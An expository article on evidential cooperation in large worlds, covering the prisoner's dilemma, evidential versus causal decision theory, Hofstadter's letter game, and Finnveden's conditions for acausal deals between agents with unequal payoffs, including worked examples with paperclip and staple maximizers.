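# Cooperation between agents with unequal payoffs when each has many copies in a large universe

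## How can agents who never meet have a reason to help each other?

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory that agents can have reason to help each other even if they live too far apart ever to communicate or affect one another. When an agent promotes a stranger's values, it gains evidence that agents elsewhere who think like it are promoting its own. Under some conditions, the help it can then expect is worth more to it than what it gives up. Caspar Oesterheld gave the first full account of the idea in 2017, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*.

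The argument combines an old puzzle about cooperation with a claim from cosmology, that the universe is much larger than the part visible from Earth and contains a great many agents. The case where both sides stand to gain and lose the same amounts comes first, because it is easiest to follow and the unequal case uses all of its parts. The amounts are often unequal. One side may give up little by helping while the other gives up a lot, or one side may be far more numerous.

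### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play the game now known as the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story about two arrested accomplices, each of whom can go free by confessing while the other stays silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a version about caps, which suits the present subject better because it is a trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to hand over a cap or keep it. Suppose that each values the cap in hand at $1 and the other's cap at $3:

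| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | Bill $3, Rose $3 | Bill $0, Rose $4 |
| **Bill keeps** | Bill $4, Rose $0 | Bill $1, Rose $1 |

Whatever Rose does, Bill is $1 better off if he keeps his cap. In game theory terms, keeping strictly dominates giving. The same is true for Rose, so both keep their caps and end up with $1 each, when a swap would have left them with $3 each. Both keeping is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own move. By convention, giving is called "cooperating" and keeping is called "defecting".

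People get out of such dilemmas by signing contracts, or by dealing with each other repeatedly, so that a player who defects today suffers for it later. Agents who never meet can do neither. They play once and never find out what the other did.

### Playing against a copy

Now suppose each player faces an exact copy of itself, with the same payoffs. The two have the same brain or program and the same information, so they will do the same thing. The only outcomes still possible are $3 each or $1 each.

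Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should weigh only what its act causes. The agent cannot causally affect the copy's choice, and defecting pays $1 more whatever the copy does, so on CDT the agent should defect even here. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on its being chosen. The agent can expect $3 if it cooperates, because the copy will have cooperated too, but only $1 if it defects, so on EDT it should cooperate. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

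Most agents are not exact copies of each other, so EDT has to use probabilities between zero and one. Let *p* be the probability that Rose gives if Bill gives, and *q* the probability that Rose gives if Bill keeps. Bill's expected payoff is 3*p* dollars if he gives and 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* dollars if he keeps. So giving is better for him when *p* − *q* is greater than one third.

That difference is the evidential influence of one agent on another, written *c*. The influence of A on B is

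c_AB = P(B cooperates | A cooperates) − P(B cooperates | A defects),

where both probabilities are A's own. It is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for an agent whose choice has nothing to do with A's. B's influence on A, c_BA, depends on B's probabilities and may be different. Lukas Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, uses this measure for a game in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3, which is the cap game with different bookkeeping. If each thinks that cooperating makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate, each expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

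### The letter game

A much smaller influence can be enough when it extends to many agents. The usual illustration comes from Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Oesterheld retells it with simpler payoffs. Twenty people receive the same letter and must each answer C or D without consulting anyone. Answering C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, while answering D adds $5 to the player's own. Each player cares only about her own bank account, and they all learn from the letter that they think in similar ways about such problems.

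Each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone answers C, and $5 if everyone answers D. A single defector among cooperators gets $43, and a single cooperator among defectors gets nothing. D is dominant because it pays $5 more whatever the others do.

Each of twenty exact copies is in effect choosing between $38 and $5. Oesterheld then considers players who are only similar: one has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third reads the letter in a different typeface. These differences are unlikely to affect the decision, so the players will very probably still decide alike. The influence of one player's choice on the others weakens as the differences begin to affect the reasoning itself. If answering C raises the probability of C by *c* for each of the other nineteen players, the expected gain is 38*c* dollars, against $5 given up, so cooperation pays when *c* is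 above about 0.13.

With only two players, cooperating never pays, because even an exact copy would return only $2 for the $5 forgone. With 1,001 players, any influence above 0.0025 would be enough.

In Oesterheld's example, a player called Dennis hopes to get the $43 by adopting the rule "everyone cooperates except me". But every other player would also be richer as the only exception. If Dennis defects for that reason, the others are likely to do the same, and then everybody defects.

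The real letter, which Hofstadter sent to twenty friends in 1983, used different payoffs. Each player's answer counted in a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen, worth $3 each if both cooperated, $1 each if both defected, and $5 to a defector whose partner cooperated. Each player would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator got $15. As the causal theorist points out, any one of the cooperators would have got $39 by switching, with the other answers held fixed.

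Hofstadter thought the mistake was to hold the other answers fixed. He argued that if reasoning determines the answer, it determines the same answer for everyone, so ideal reasoners will either all cooperate or all defect. One friend, Scott Buresh, came close to this argument. He assumed that the others were thinking the same way he was, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and concluded that about a third of them would. But he then treated that fraction as fixed and defected. Those who cooperated mostly did so for unrelated reasons, such as not wanting to go on record as a defector. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the argument is sound, but it is a good reason not to assume that clever people will decide alike, and to care about values of *c* well below 1.

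### Influence without any contact

Hofstadter used an example from arithmetic to show that "if I choose C, so will the others" doesn't require a belief in telepathy. In the example, sealed envelopes hold other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. Someone who has just worked out 49 will expect to find 49 in the envelopes. If she then checks her work and corrects it to 39, she will expect 39. Her correction doesn't alter the answers in the envelopes, but it changes what she expects them to be because she assumes the others are doing the same calculation.

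Evidential influence is a belief of this sort. No signal passes between the agents, and neither causes the other to do anything. An observer also couldn't simply infer the influence from a record of past behaviour. Oesterheld points out that two similar agents who made the same decision every time would show no correlation in the data, because neither ever varied.

New information can therefore destroy the reason to cooperate. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker whose predictions are almost never wrong tells a player who has not yet posted her answer that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so her influence drops to about zero, and she should defect under both EDT and CDT. But the others have been told much the same thing, and nearly all of them defect for the same reason. Nearly everyone ends up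 poorer than if the postal worker had told them nothing.

An updateless player follows the policy they would have wanted before learning their own position. If they would have wanted everybody to ignore the postal worker, they keep cooperating after hearing the prediction.

### Why the size of the universe matters

Oesterheld does not expect the argument to change much on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, and they seldom make decisions in similar enough ways. Nobody here can observe distant agents, so we lack that better evidence about them. There may also be very many of them.

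*Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, explains that we can't see beyond the observable universe because light from further away has not had time to reach us since the Big Bang. Seeing nothing there is therefore no evidence that nothing exists there. Oesterheld discusses several theories on which much more does exist. Space may be infinite, which the cosmologist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular model. The universe may expand and collapse in endless cycles. Eternal inflation would produce many universes with different physical constants. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted in a few tentative polls, our universe has many branches. Any of these theories could allow for many copies of each agent. They all extend well-supported physics beyond the region anyone can check,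 so the large universe remains an assumption, though a well-motivated one.

If there are enough civilisations, even an unusual way of reasoning will turn up many times. The agents do not need to match in every detail. If one agent must decide whether to press a red button and another whether to press a blue one, and the buttons do the same thing, the colour is unlikely to matter. Here, an agent's "copies" are agents who share its values and face the same kind of decision, though they may well decide differently. A large universe would contain many copies of both an agent and its potential trading partners.

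Even weak influence adds up across enough agents. In Oesterheld's illustration, 99.99% of all agents have no correlation with us, but a billion others are each 1% more likely to cooperate if we do, so our cooperating means ten million more cooperators in expectation. This calculation leaves out what copies who share our values would give up. In the letter game everyone had a separate bank account, but in a large universe an agent's cooperation is also evidence that copies with its values are giving things up too. The calculation also assumes that we have some influence on agents with different values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks it plausible that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not.

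An agent who is unsure how large the universe is may still have reason to act as if it is large. If there is a 50% chance that other civilisations exist, the agent's decision matters far more in the case where they do. Oesterheld notes that this argument fails for someone who cares about average welfare, since one agent can shift an average more easily in a small universe.

If the universe is infinite and already contains infinite amounts of good and bad, no act seems to change the total. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that this could be a strong objection, but notes that it would apply equally to any ethics that adds up consequences. Formal work on evidential cooperation in large worlds usually assumes a finite number of agents and leaves this problem unsolved.

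### What an agent has to value

None of this gives an agent a reason to act unless it cares about how the world goes, not only about its own conduct or experiences, and that concern extends to places it will never see. Oesterheld adds that others must be able to work out roughly what the agent values and have some way to promote it. He imagines a species, the Namuhs, who understand the argument but care only about other Namuhs. Their bodies could not exist under the physical laws of our region, so nobody here can do anything for them.

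Most of the mathematics also needs values to be additive. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, defines the condition as

u_i(a) = Σ_j u_ij(a_j).

Here u_i(a) is the value to agent *i* of everything that all the agents do, and u_ij(a_j) is the value to *i* of what agent *j* does in its own part of the universe. The first is the sum of the second over all agents *j*. A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, has additive values, but an average utilitarian does not, because the value of one more happy civilisation depends on how well everybody else is doing. With additive values, each distant agent that cooperates adds a fixed amount whatever happens elsewhere, just as each C in the letter game was worth $2.

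Even when an agent's values are additive, returns can diminish within a single region, and this is one source of gains from trade. In Oesterheld's example, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering is left. It can reduce the remainder, worth 1 unit to its own values, or build a society full of art, science and happy lives, worth 100 units to the values of others. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art could also do more for the other's values than for its own, because its world has plenty of art and a lot of suffering that could be relieved with few resources.

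### Where the idea came from

Philosophers were discussing cooperation between similar reasoners by the late 1970s. Hofstadter introduced the word "superrational" in June 1983 for reasoners who take into account that the others are reasoning as they are. Leslie (1991) described a cosmic version, in which he imagined having a double in the other half of the universe. He could ensure that the double threw a stone by throwing one himself, which he called "quasi-causing" the throw. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) analysed superrationality at length, but only among agents on Earth.

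Oesterheld connected it with a large universe full of agents who want different things, and called the result multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), a name that came before ECL. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work under both names and says the subject is not one of the organisation's current research priorities. Treutlein wrote a game-theoretic model in 2018 and revised it in 2023. Also in 2023, Finnveden considered the case where one side gives up far less to help than the other does, and derived a condition for when a deal is still possible.

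## When can two lone agents with unequal stakes strike a deal?

In the game where Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3, with an influence of 0.5 each way, the obvious deal is for both to pay. If they have different things to offer, they must also work out how much help each should give. They can't discuss it, so a "deal" between them is a pair of actions, one each, that both can work out alone and expect to profit from.

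### Five dollars against any sum

Finnveden then makes the game unequal. If Alice pays $1, Bob receives $5, while Bob can send Alice as much or as little of his own money as he likes. Both must act before seeing what the other does, and each still has an influence of 0.5 on the other.

Suppose the deal is that Alice pays her $1 and Bob sends her *t* dollars. By doing her part, Alice becomes 50 percentage points more confident of receiving the transfer, so she expects to gain 0.5*t* − 1 dollars, which is positive if *t* is more than 2. Bob gives up *t* dollars and expects 0.5 × $5 = $2.50 in return, so he gains if *t* is less than 2.50. Any transfer between $2 and $2.50 benefits both. Finnveden thinks $2.33 would be the most natural choice, because it gives each the same expected gain of about $0.17.

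The range is narrow because the influence is weak. If each were certain that the other would act the same way, Alice would accept anything above $1 and Bob would send anything below $5. As influence falls, Alice needs more and Bob is willing to send less. At an influence of about 0.45, both limits reach $2.24, and below that there is no transfer both would accept.

An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *What should superrational players do in asymmetric games*, has a similar example for players who reason exactly alike. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to Alice and 18 to Bob, and mutual defection is worth 4 to each, so Alice would rather both defected. If Bob also pays her between 2 and 14, mutual cooperation is better for both. A payment of 8 leaves each with 10.

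### The general condition

Let l_A be how much worse the outcome is by Alice's values when she cooperates, and g_A how much better it is by her values when Bob cooperates. Let l_B and g_B be the corresponding quantities for Bob. A deal is worthwhile for Alice if c_AB × g_A > l_A, and for Bob if c_BA × g_B > l_B.

Now let Bob scale his help up or down by any positive factor *k*, with his cost changing in proportion. In the dollar example, *k* can be the number of dollars he sends. The two requirements become

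c_AB × k × g_A > l_A and c_BA × g_B > k × l_B.

Some value of *k* meets both requirements exactly when

c_AB × c_BA × G > 1, where G = (g_A × g_B) / (l_A × l_B).

Finnveden calls g_B/l_A Alice's leverage at helping Bob. It is how much Bob gains for each unit Alice gives up. Bob's leverage at helping Alice is g_A/l_B, and G is the product of the two.

To prove the condition, divide what each side expects to get by what it gives up:

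R_A = (c_AB × k × g_A) / l_A and R_B = (c_BA × g_B) / (k × l_B).

Each side profits when its own ratio is above 1. If we multiply the two ratios, *k* cancels and leaves c_AB × c_BA × G. So if some *k* puts both ratios above 1, this product must be above 1 too.

Conversely, suppose the product is above 1. Raising *k* increases Alice's ratio and lowers Bob's, so at some *k* the two ratios are equal. Each then equals the square root of the product, which is also above 1, so both profit at that *k*.

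In the dollar example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25. The ratios are equal when Bob sends $2.24, and each side then expects to get back about 12% more than it gives up. The product also measures the room for agreement, because the largest transfer Bob would make, $2.50, is 1.25 times the smallest Alice would accept.

At least one of Alice and Bob must be able to do the scaling, but it doesn't matter which. If Bob could send only $3 or nothing, the product would still be 1.25, but he would expect to lose $0.50 by sending it. He could avoid this by sending the $3 with probability 7/9, which costs him $2.33 on average. A commenter on the LessWrong post makes a similar point about its example. Even without side payments, if Alice cooperates 45% of the time and Bob 70%, they average 5.91 and 7.95, both better than the 4 each gets from mutual defection.

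### When one side has less influence than the other

The condition multiplies the two influences together, so the G required for a deal rises quickly as they weaken. G must be more than 4 if both influences are 0.5, and more than 100 if both are 0.1.

The two influences can also differ. In Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before deciding, each learns whether that person has paid. (To start the process, one of them, picked at random, hears a made-up answer.) Each has good evidence about the right-hand neighbour's choice and none about the left-hand neighbour's. So from each person's perspective, they have little influence on the right-hand neighbour's choice but may still have a lot on the left-hand neighbour's.

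Differences like this needn't prevent a deal between two agents. Influences of 0.9 and 0.3 have a product of 0.27, which is slightly better than the 0.25 from influences of 0.5 each way. But the agent more confident in its influence will accept worse terms. If Alice's influence on Bob were 0.8 in the $5 game, she would accept anything above $1.25.

Two agents cannot make a deal if either has zero influence on the other, however large G is. If Bob thinks his choice tells him nothing about Alice's, he has no reason to pay her, and so she has no reason to pay him. Adding a third agent can make a deal possible. In another of Finnveden's examples, each of three people can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has the same on Carol, and Carol has the same on Alice, with none in the other direction. Alice gains nothing by paying Bob, since that is evidence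 only that Bob will pay Carol. But if she pays Carol, who thinks she can influence Alice, that is evidence that Bob will likewise pay the person who thinks she can influence him, which is Alice. Alice expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

### No common unit of utility

The condition applies to agents with different values even if they have no shared currency, such as dollars, for comparing their gains and losses. If Alice multiplies all her utilities by 100, g_A and l_A grow by the same factor, so g_A/l_A and G don't change. The same is true if Bob rescales his utilities, so applying the condition doesn't require deciding whether a paperclip matters more to one agent than a staple does to the other.

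This applies only to whether a deal exists. The $2.33 transfer was chosen to give both sides equal gains, which assumes that a dollar counts the same for each. If each dollar counted as 1 unit for Alice and 100 for Bob, equal gains would require a transfer of just under $2.50. Other principles for choosing among the acceptable terms avoid such comparisons.

### What counts as the same choice?

Exact copies facing the same options will do the same thing, but Alice and Bob face different options. Alice is deciding whether to pay $1, and Bob is deciding how much to send. It isn't obvious why her paying should be evidence that he will send $2.33 rather than $2.10 or nothing.

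*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), lists many ways potential partners could differ, including how common their values are, how easy those values are to benefit, and how much they know about one another. It argues that whether two agents face relevantly similar decisions depends on how abstractly the agents think about those decisions. They may do quite different things and still follow the same general policy, such as helping other value systems a lot when they give up little by doing so.

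Finnveden takes this further by counting "decide what to do using this rule" as an action. Alice and Bob make the same choice if both adopt the same rule for finding a deal, even if following it means doing different things. In the $5 game, the 0.5 is each agent's influence over whether the other follows the rule.

Economists face a related problem when they model people who ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026) gives an example with two people whose incomes are 1 and 3. Each decides how much to put into a common fund, and each person's payoff is the total fund multiplied by the income that person keeps. If each maximizes only their own payoff, the poorer one contributes nothing and the richer one contributes 1.5, so their payoffs are 1.5 and 2.25.

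Suppose that acting alike means giving the same share of income. Both people would then choose to give half, which raises the fund to 2 but lowers the poorer person's payoff from 1.5 to 1. Grillo instead treats contributions as alike if they give both people the same gain over the uncooperative outcome. The two people then contribute 0.1875 and 1.8125, and each gains 0.125. These agents cooperate on moral principle, so we can't learn from the model how much evidence one real agent's choice gives about another's. But an obvious way of matching actions can leave one side worse off than no cooperation, which is a good reason to match them by their results.

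### A rule for finding the deal

Finnveden proposes a rule of this kind, which an agent would follow as closely as it can:

1. Consider everyone else who is deciding what to do, and look for joint plans that give each of you an action.
2. Keep only the plans that you expect to be better for your values than simply pursuing those values yourself. To judge this, estimate how much more likely the others are to follow a similar rule if you follow this one.
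3. Of these, keep only the plans that every other participant would also expect to benefit from, given how much influence each thinks it has.
4. Choose a plan that is easy to agree on without talking. It should share the gains fairly, and no other plan should be better for everyone. It should also either stand out as a natural choice or still work if others arrive at a slightly different plan.
5. Do your part.

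In the $5 game, the second and third steps leave transfers between $2 and $2.50, and the fourth might select $2.33. If no agent has influence on another, each should pursue its own values under the rule.

The argument for adopting the rule is that agents who follow it change course only when they expect their own values to benefit. This argument doesn't depend on Alice's options or values, so Bob could adopt the rule for the same reason. Finnveden therefore thinks it plausible that one agent's adopting the rule is substantial evidence that others will. But applying the rule requires a numerical estimate of that influence, and the argument makes high influence plausible without providing one.

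### Doubts about the rule

Finnveden raises several doubts about the rule. It is easiest to defend when everybody knows what everybody else believes, and it may not work when agents are guessing wildly about one another's beliefs and guesses. A person also could not follow it exactly. Someone who follows a rough version in good faith has to hope that doing so is evidence about agents who use a much more advanced version, but those agents might change the rule considerably on reflection.

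CLR worries that people will misjudge which rule they are following. It imagines one group that shares its priorities with most others and so sees no need to think hard about unusual values. A second group has unusual values and takes great care to protect minorities. Each group may believe it has picked a rule that everyone will follow, but each has picked its rule for a reason peculiar to its own position. Each group's choice is therefore poor evidence about what the other will do.

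Another problem is that the rule compares cooperating with not cooperating at all, when an agent might do better with a different form of cooperation. Finnveden illustrates this with a game for three players, who can be called Ida, Jan and Kay:

- Ida can press a button that takes $1 from herself and $1 from Kay and gives Jan $3.
- Jan can press a button that takes $1 from himself and $1 from Kay and gives Ida $3.
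- Kay can press a button that takes $1 from herself and gives Ida and Jan $1 each.
- All three can transfer money to one another.

If only Ida and Jan press their buttons, they get $2 each and Kay loses $2. If all three press, Ida and Jan get $3 each and Kay loses $3, which leaves a total of $3 to share. That is not enough to give Ida and Jan the $2 each they could get without Kay and also keep Kay from losing money.

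If all three followed the rule exactly, each would end up with more than they started with. But Ida can reason that if she cooperates with Jan alone, he will probably do the same, and she will be better off. Finnveden thinks this outcome is more likely. Kay might still press her button in the hope that the others will compensate her, so that she loses $1.50 instead of $2. This reasoning requires her to assume that Ida and Jan will cooperate whatever she does, while the rule is based on the assumption that they probably won't cooperate unless she does. Two lone agents do not have this problem, since neither has anyone else to team up with.

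### Paperclips and staples

Even two agents who follow the rule perfectly may not find a deal. In Finnveden's example, Alice wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, and Bob wants as many staples as possible. They live in different parts of the universe. In Alice's part, a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1, while in Bob's, both cost $6. Each thinks that following the rule makes the other only 10 percentage points more likely to follow it.

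For every paperclip she gives up, Alice can make 6 staples, so l_A = 1 and g_B = 6. Bob can make one paperclip for every staple he gives up, so l_B = 1 and g_A = 1. G is therefore 6, and the product is

0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06.

Alice would need Bob to promise more than 10 paperclips to make up for the one she loses, because her cooperating makes him only 10 percentage points more likely to deliver. But her 6 staples are worth only 0.6 of a staple to him in expectation, so he would make at most 0.6 of a paperclip in return, and no value of *k* works for both of them. With the same costs, two lone agents could trade only if each had an influence of more than about 0.41, though a much weaker influence can be enough when each has many copies.

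## Why do many copies on each side make more deals possible?

Alice, who wants paperclips, and Bob, who wants staples, could not make a deal when each was alone, because their influence on each other was 0.1, far below the 0.41 they needed. Finnveden then moves them to a large universe that contains huge numbers of paperclip maximizers in Alice's situation ("clippers") and staple maximizers in Bob's ("staplers"). A clipper can still make 6 staples by giving up one paperclip, and a stapler can still make one paperclip by giving up one staple. Each clipper still has an influence of only 0.1 on each stapler, and vice versa.

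The new element is the influence within each group. The clippers are similar but not identical. Alice thinks that if she joins a deal, each of the other clippers is 20 percentage points more likely to join too, and the staplers think the same about one another. This matters to Alice because she values paperclips anywhere in the universe, so she counts a paperclip given up by another clipper as the same loss as one she gives up herself.

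### A million on each side

Suppose there are a million clippers and a million staplers. Under the deal, each clipper gives up one paperclip to make 6 staples, and each stapler gives up *k* staples to make *k* paperclips. Alice's expectations might look like this:

| | If Alice joins | If Alice declines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clippers who join** | 600,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| **Staplers who join** | 550,000 | 450,000 | 100,000 |

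If she joins, she expects 200,000 more clippers to join, which means 200,000 fewer paperclips. She also gives up one paperclip herself, which is negligible. But she expects 100,000 more staplers to join and make *k* paperclips each, so she expects a net gain in paperclips if *k* is more than 2.

Bob's joining is evidence that 200,000 more staplers will give up *k* staples each, and that 100,000 more clippers will make 6 staples each. He gains if 600,000 is more than 200,000*k*, so *k* has to be less than 3.

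Any *k* between 2 and 3 therefore gives both an expected net gain. At *k* = 2.4, Alice expects to gain 240,000 paperclips from the staplers and lose 200,000 from the clippers, for a net gain of 40,000. Bob expects to gain 600,000 staples and lose 480,000, for a net gain of 120,000.

These gains are small compared with what the groups could achieve together. If everybody joined at *k* = 2.4, there would be 1.4 million more paperclips and 3.6 million more staples than if nobody did. Alice can't expect that much from joining, because her choice is only weak evidence about what everybody else will do.

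### The condition for large groups

Let n_A be the number of agents in Alice's situation and n_B the number in Bob's. If values are additive, joining changes Alice's expected value by

n_B × c_AB × *k* × g_A − (n_A − 1) × c_AA × l_A − l_A.

The first term is what she expects to gain from the other side, the second is what she expects other agents with her values to give up, and the third is her own cost. If n_A is very large, the third term is negligible and n_A − 1 is practically n_A. Alice then profits if

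n_B × c_AB × *k* × g_A > n_A × c_AA × l_A,

and Bob profits if

n_A × c_BA × g_B > n_B × c_BB × *k* × l_B.

As in the case of two lone agents, we can divide each side's expected gain by its expected loss and multiply the two ratios. The terms *k* cancel, and so do n_A and n_B, because better terms can make up for a difference in numbers. Some deal is worthwhile for both sides exactly when

(c_AB × c_BA) / (c_AA × c_BB) × G > 1.

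For the clippers and staplers, the fraction is (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.25. Multiplying by G, which is 6, gives 1.5.

Treutlein also drops the agent's own contribution when the number of agents is large. The agent compares its gain from the cooperation of agents with other values to its loss from the cooperation of agents who share its values. It weights each by how common it believes that kind of agent to be, much as n_A and n_B serve as weights here, so an agent certain that everyone shared its values would have nobody to trade with.

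### Why the numbers help

When Alice has no copies, she is certain to lose the paperclips she gives up but can't be certain that Bob will help, so she needs more than 10 paperclips in return for each one.

In a large universe, her own paperclip is only about one in 200,000 of those she expects to lose. The rest are paperclips that other clippers might give up, and she has only a 0.2 influence on each of those decisions. She therefore has to discount nearly all of the loss as well as the gain, so the trade depends on the ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 instead of 0.1 to 1. She needs just over 2 paperclips for each one given up. Bob's position improves by the same factor of 5, and together these changes reduce the G required for a deal from more than 100 to more than 4.

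A million staplers multiply Alice's expected gain, but a million clippers also multiply her expected loss, so having many potential partners doesn't by itself explain why she benefits. Suppose all the clippers were exact copies of one another, and so were all the staplers. Then c_AA and c_BB would both be 1. If Alice joined, a million clippers would be certain to give up their paperclips, in return for an expected 100,000*k* from the staplers, so she would again need *k* to be above 10. Each group would in effect be one very large agent, so the condition would be the same as for two lone agents, and the product would again be 0.06.

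Oesterheld gives a calculation in which the number of agents makes no difference, for a similar reason. In it, *n* agents have unrelated values and perfectly correlated decisions. Each can produce b_u units of value for itself or b_other units for each of *m* agents chosen at random. If everyone chooses to help, each agent expects to be helped *n* × (*m*/*n*) = *m* times. Helping is therefore better if *m* × b_other is greater than b_u, whatever *n* is.

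So deals become easier because copies on the same side are imperfectly correlated. No contract binds these groups, and each agent considers only what its own choice is evidence for. The weaker the evidence Alice's joining gives her about the other clippers' choices, the smaller the loss she expects from joining. In an ordinary bargain, by contrast, a united group would normally be better at keeping its side.

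Influence can vary between pairs within a group, because only the average enters the sum. If exact copies of each agent made up a tenth of its group, and the agent had an influence of 0.2 on the rest, its average influence would be 0.28. The product would fall to about 0.77, and no terms would suit both sides.

### What a weak influence can mean

In Alice's table, 60% of the clippers joined if she did and 40% if she did not. Her decision would be the same with 30% and 10%, or any other pair of figures 20 points apart. *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* includes an informal proof of this for two agents. Let α be the probability Alice assigns to her and Bob being "entangled", meaning that they are sure to make the same choice, and let Γ be the probability that Bob cooperates if they are not. Bob then cooperates with probability α + Γ(1 − α) if Alice does,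 and Γ(1 − α) if she doesn't. The difference is α, so α is her influence on him.

With additive payoffs, α is the only probability Alice needs. For example, in the cap game with Bill and Rose, the threshold stays at one third no matter how likely Rose is to give up her cap anyway.

Γ can matter when payoffs aren't additive. In the games in Hofstadter's real letter, cooperating costs $1 if the other player defects but $2 if the other player cooperates. The threshold for α becomes (Γ + 1)/(Γ + 3), which rises from one third to one half as Γ goes from 0 to 1. Players would therefore have to estimate Γ, the probability that others cooperate for unrelated reasons. Alice doesn't need this estimate because each stapler who joins adds the same number of paperclips, whatever everyone else does.

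An influence of 0.1 is also compatible with different beliefs about how the staplers' choices are connected to hers. She might think that each of them separately becomes a little more likely to join, or that there is a 10% chance that they all reason exactly as she does and a 90% chance that there is no connection. She expects 100,000 more staplers to join in both cases, but in the second she is taking a gamble.

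This difference bears on the worry that the argument is a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward determines a decision. Oesterheld replies that weak influence over many agents makes some benefit very likely, provided that their decisions are mostly independent. If each ball in a box of a million has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. The reply is weaker if the weak influence comes from a single doubt that applies to every agent, such as whether distant agents reason like Alice at all. An agent who maximizes expected value would join in either case, but a more cautious one might not.

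### Relative influence

Finnveden rearranges the influences in the condition in two ways. The first is

(c_AB / c_AA) × (c_BA / c_BB).

Here, each ratio compares an agent's influence on the other side with its influence on its own side. Suppose Alice decides she has been overestimating all her influence a hundredfold, so that it is 0.001 on each stapler and 0.002 on each clipper. The ratio is still one half, so she still accepts any *k* above 2, although her expected gain from joining at *k* = 2.4 falls from 40,000 paperclips to about 400. For two lone agents, a hundredfold drop in both influences would raise the required G by a factor of 10,000.

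This only works if there are so many clippers that her own paperclip is a negligible part of the loss. With a million clippers and an influence of one in a million, her own paperclip would be about half of the loss.

The other arrangement is

(c_BA / c_AA) × (c_AB / c_BB).

The first ratio compares the staplers' influence on clippers with the clippers' influence on one another. Suppose clippers are erratic, so that anybody's choice is only half as much evidence about what clippers will do. Then c_BA falls to 0.05 and c_AA to 0.1. The product remains 1.5, but the workable terms move from between 2 and 3 to between 1 and 1.5. Alice expects to lose less by joining, and Bob has less reason to expect clippers to reciprocate.

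Finnveden expects these ratios to usually be below 1, because agents probably have more influence on those who are more like them. A ratio can exceed 1 when the two sides disagree about decision theory. If clippers thought that all their influence was three times as strong, c_AB would be 0.3 and c_AA would be 0.6. In the second arrangement, c_AB / c_BB would be 1.5, but c_BA / c_AA would fall to about 0.17, and their product would still be 0.25.

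For these reasons, Finnveden is fairly convinced that the whole fraction should be below 1 in all reasonable situations, but has no precise account of what the agents' beliefs must be like to guarantee this. The fraction cannot exceed 1 if everyone starts with the same probabilities and these would not change if any two members of a group swapped places. Let X be the unknown fraction of clippers who join and Y the unknown fraction of staplers who do.

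For a choice between two options, one agent's influence on another is the covariance of their choices divided by the variance of its own choice. In a very large group, the covariance of two clippers' choices is the variance of X, and the covariance of a clipper's choice and a stapler's is the covariance of X and Y. The variances of the individual choices cancel, so that

(c_AB × c_BA) / (c_AA × c_BB) = Cov(X, Y)² / (Var(X) × Var(Y)).

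The right-hand side is the square of the correlation between the two groups' rates of joining, which cannot be more than 1. In the example it is 0.25, so the correlation is 0.5. If the correlation were perfect, any G above 1 would be enough. If agents are much more correlated with those who share their values than with others, as DiGiovanni thinks plausible, the square could be far smaller. If it were 0.01, G would have to be more than 100.

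### Changing one quantity at a time

A deal between the clippers and staplers exists, but not by a wide margin. The table gives the result of doubling or halving each quantity while leaving the others as they were:

| Change | Product | Alice needs *k* above | Bob needs *k* below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| G doubles to 12 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| G halves to 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cross-group influences double to 0.2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
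| Cross-group influences halve to 0.05 | 0.375 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Within-group influences double to 0.4 | 0.375 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Within-group influences halve to 0.1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The rows for G vary the price of staples where the clippers live. G doubles if a staple costs them $0.50 instead of $1, and halves if it costs $2. The deal is no longer possible once the price reaches $1.50, where G is 4.

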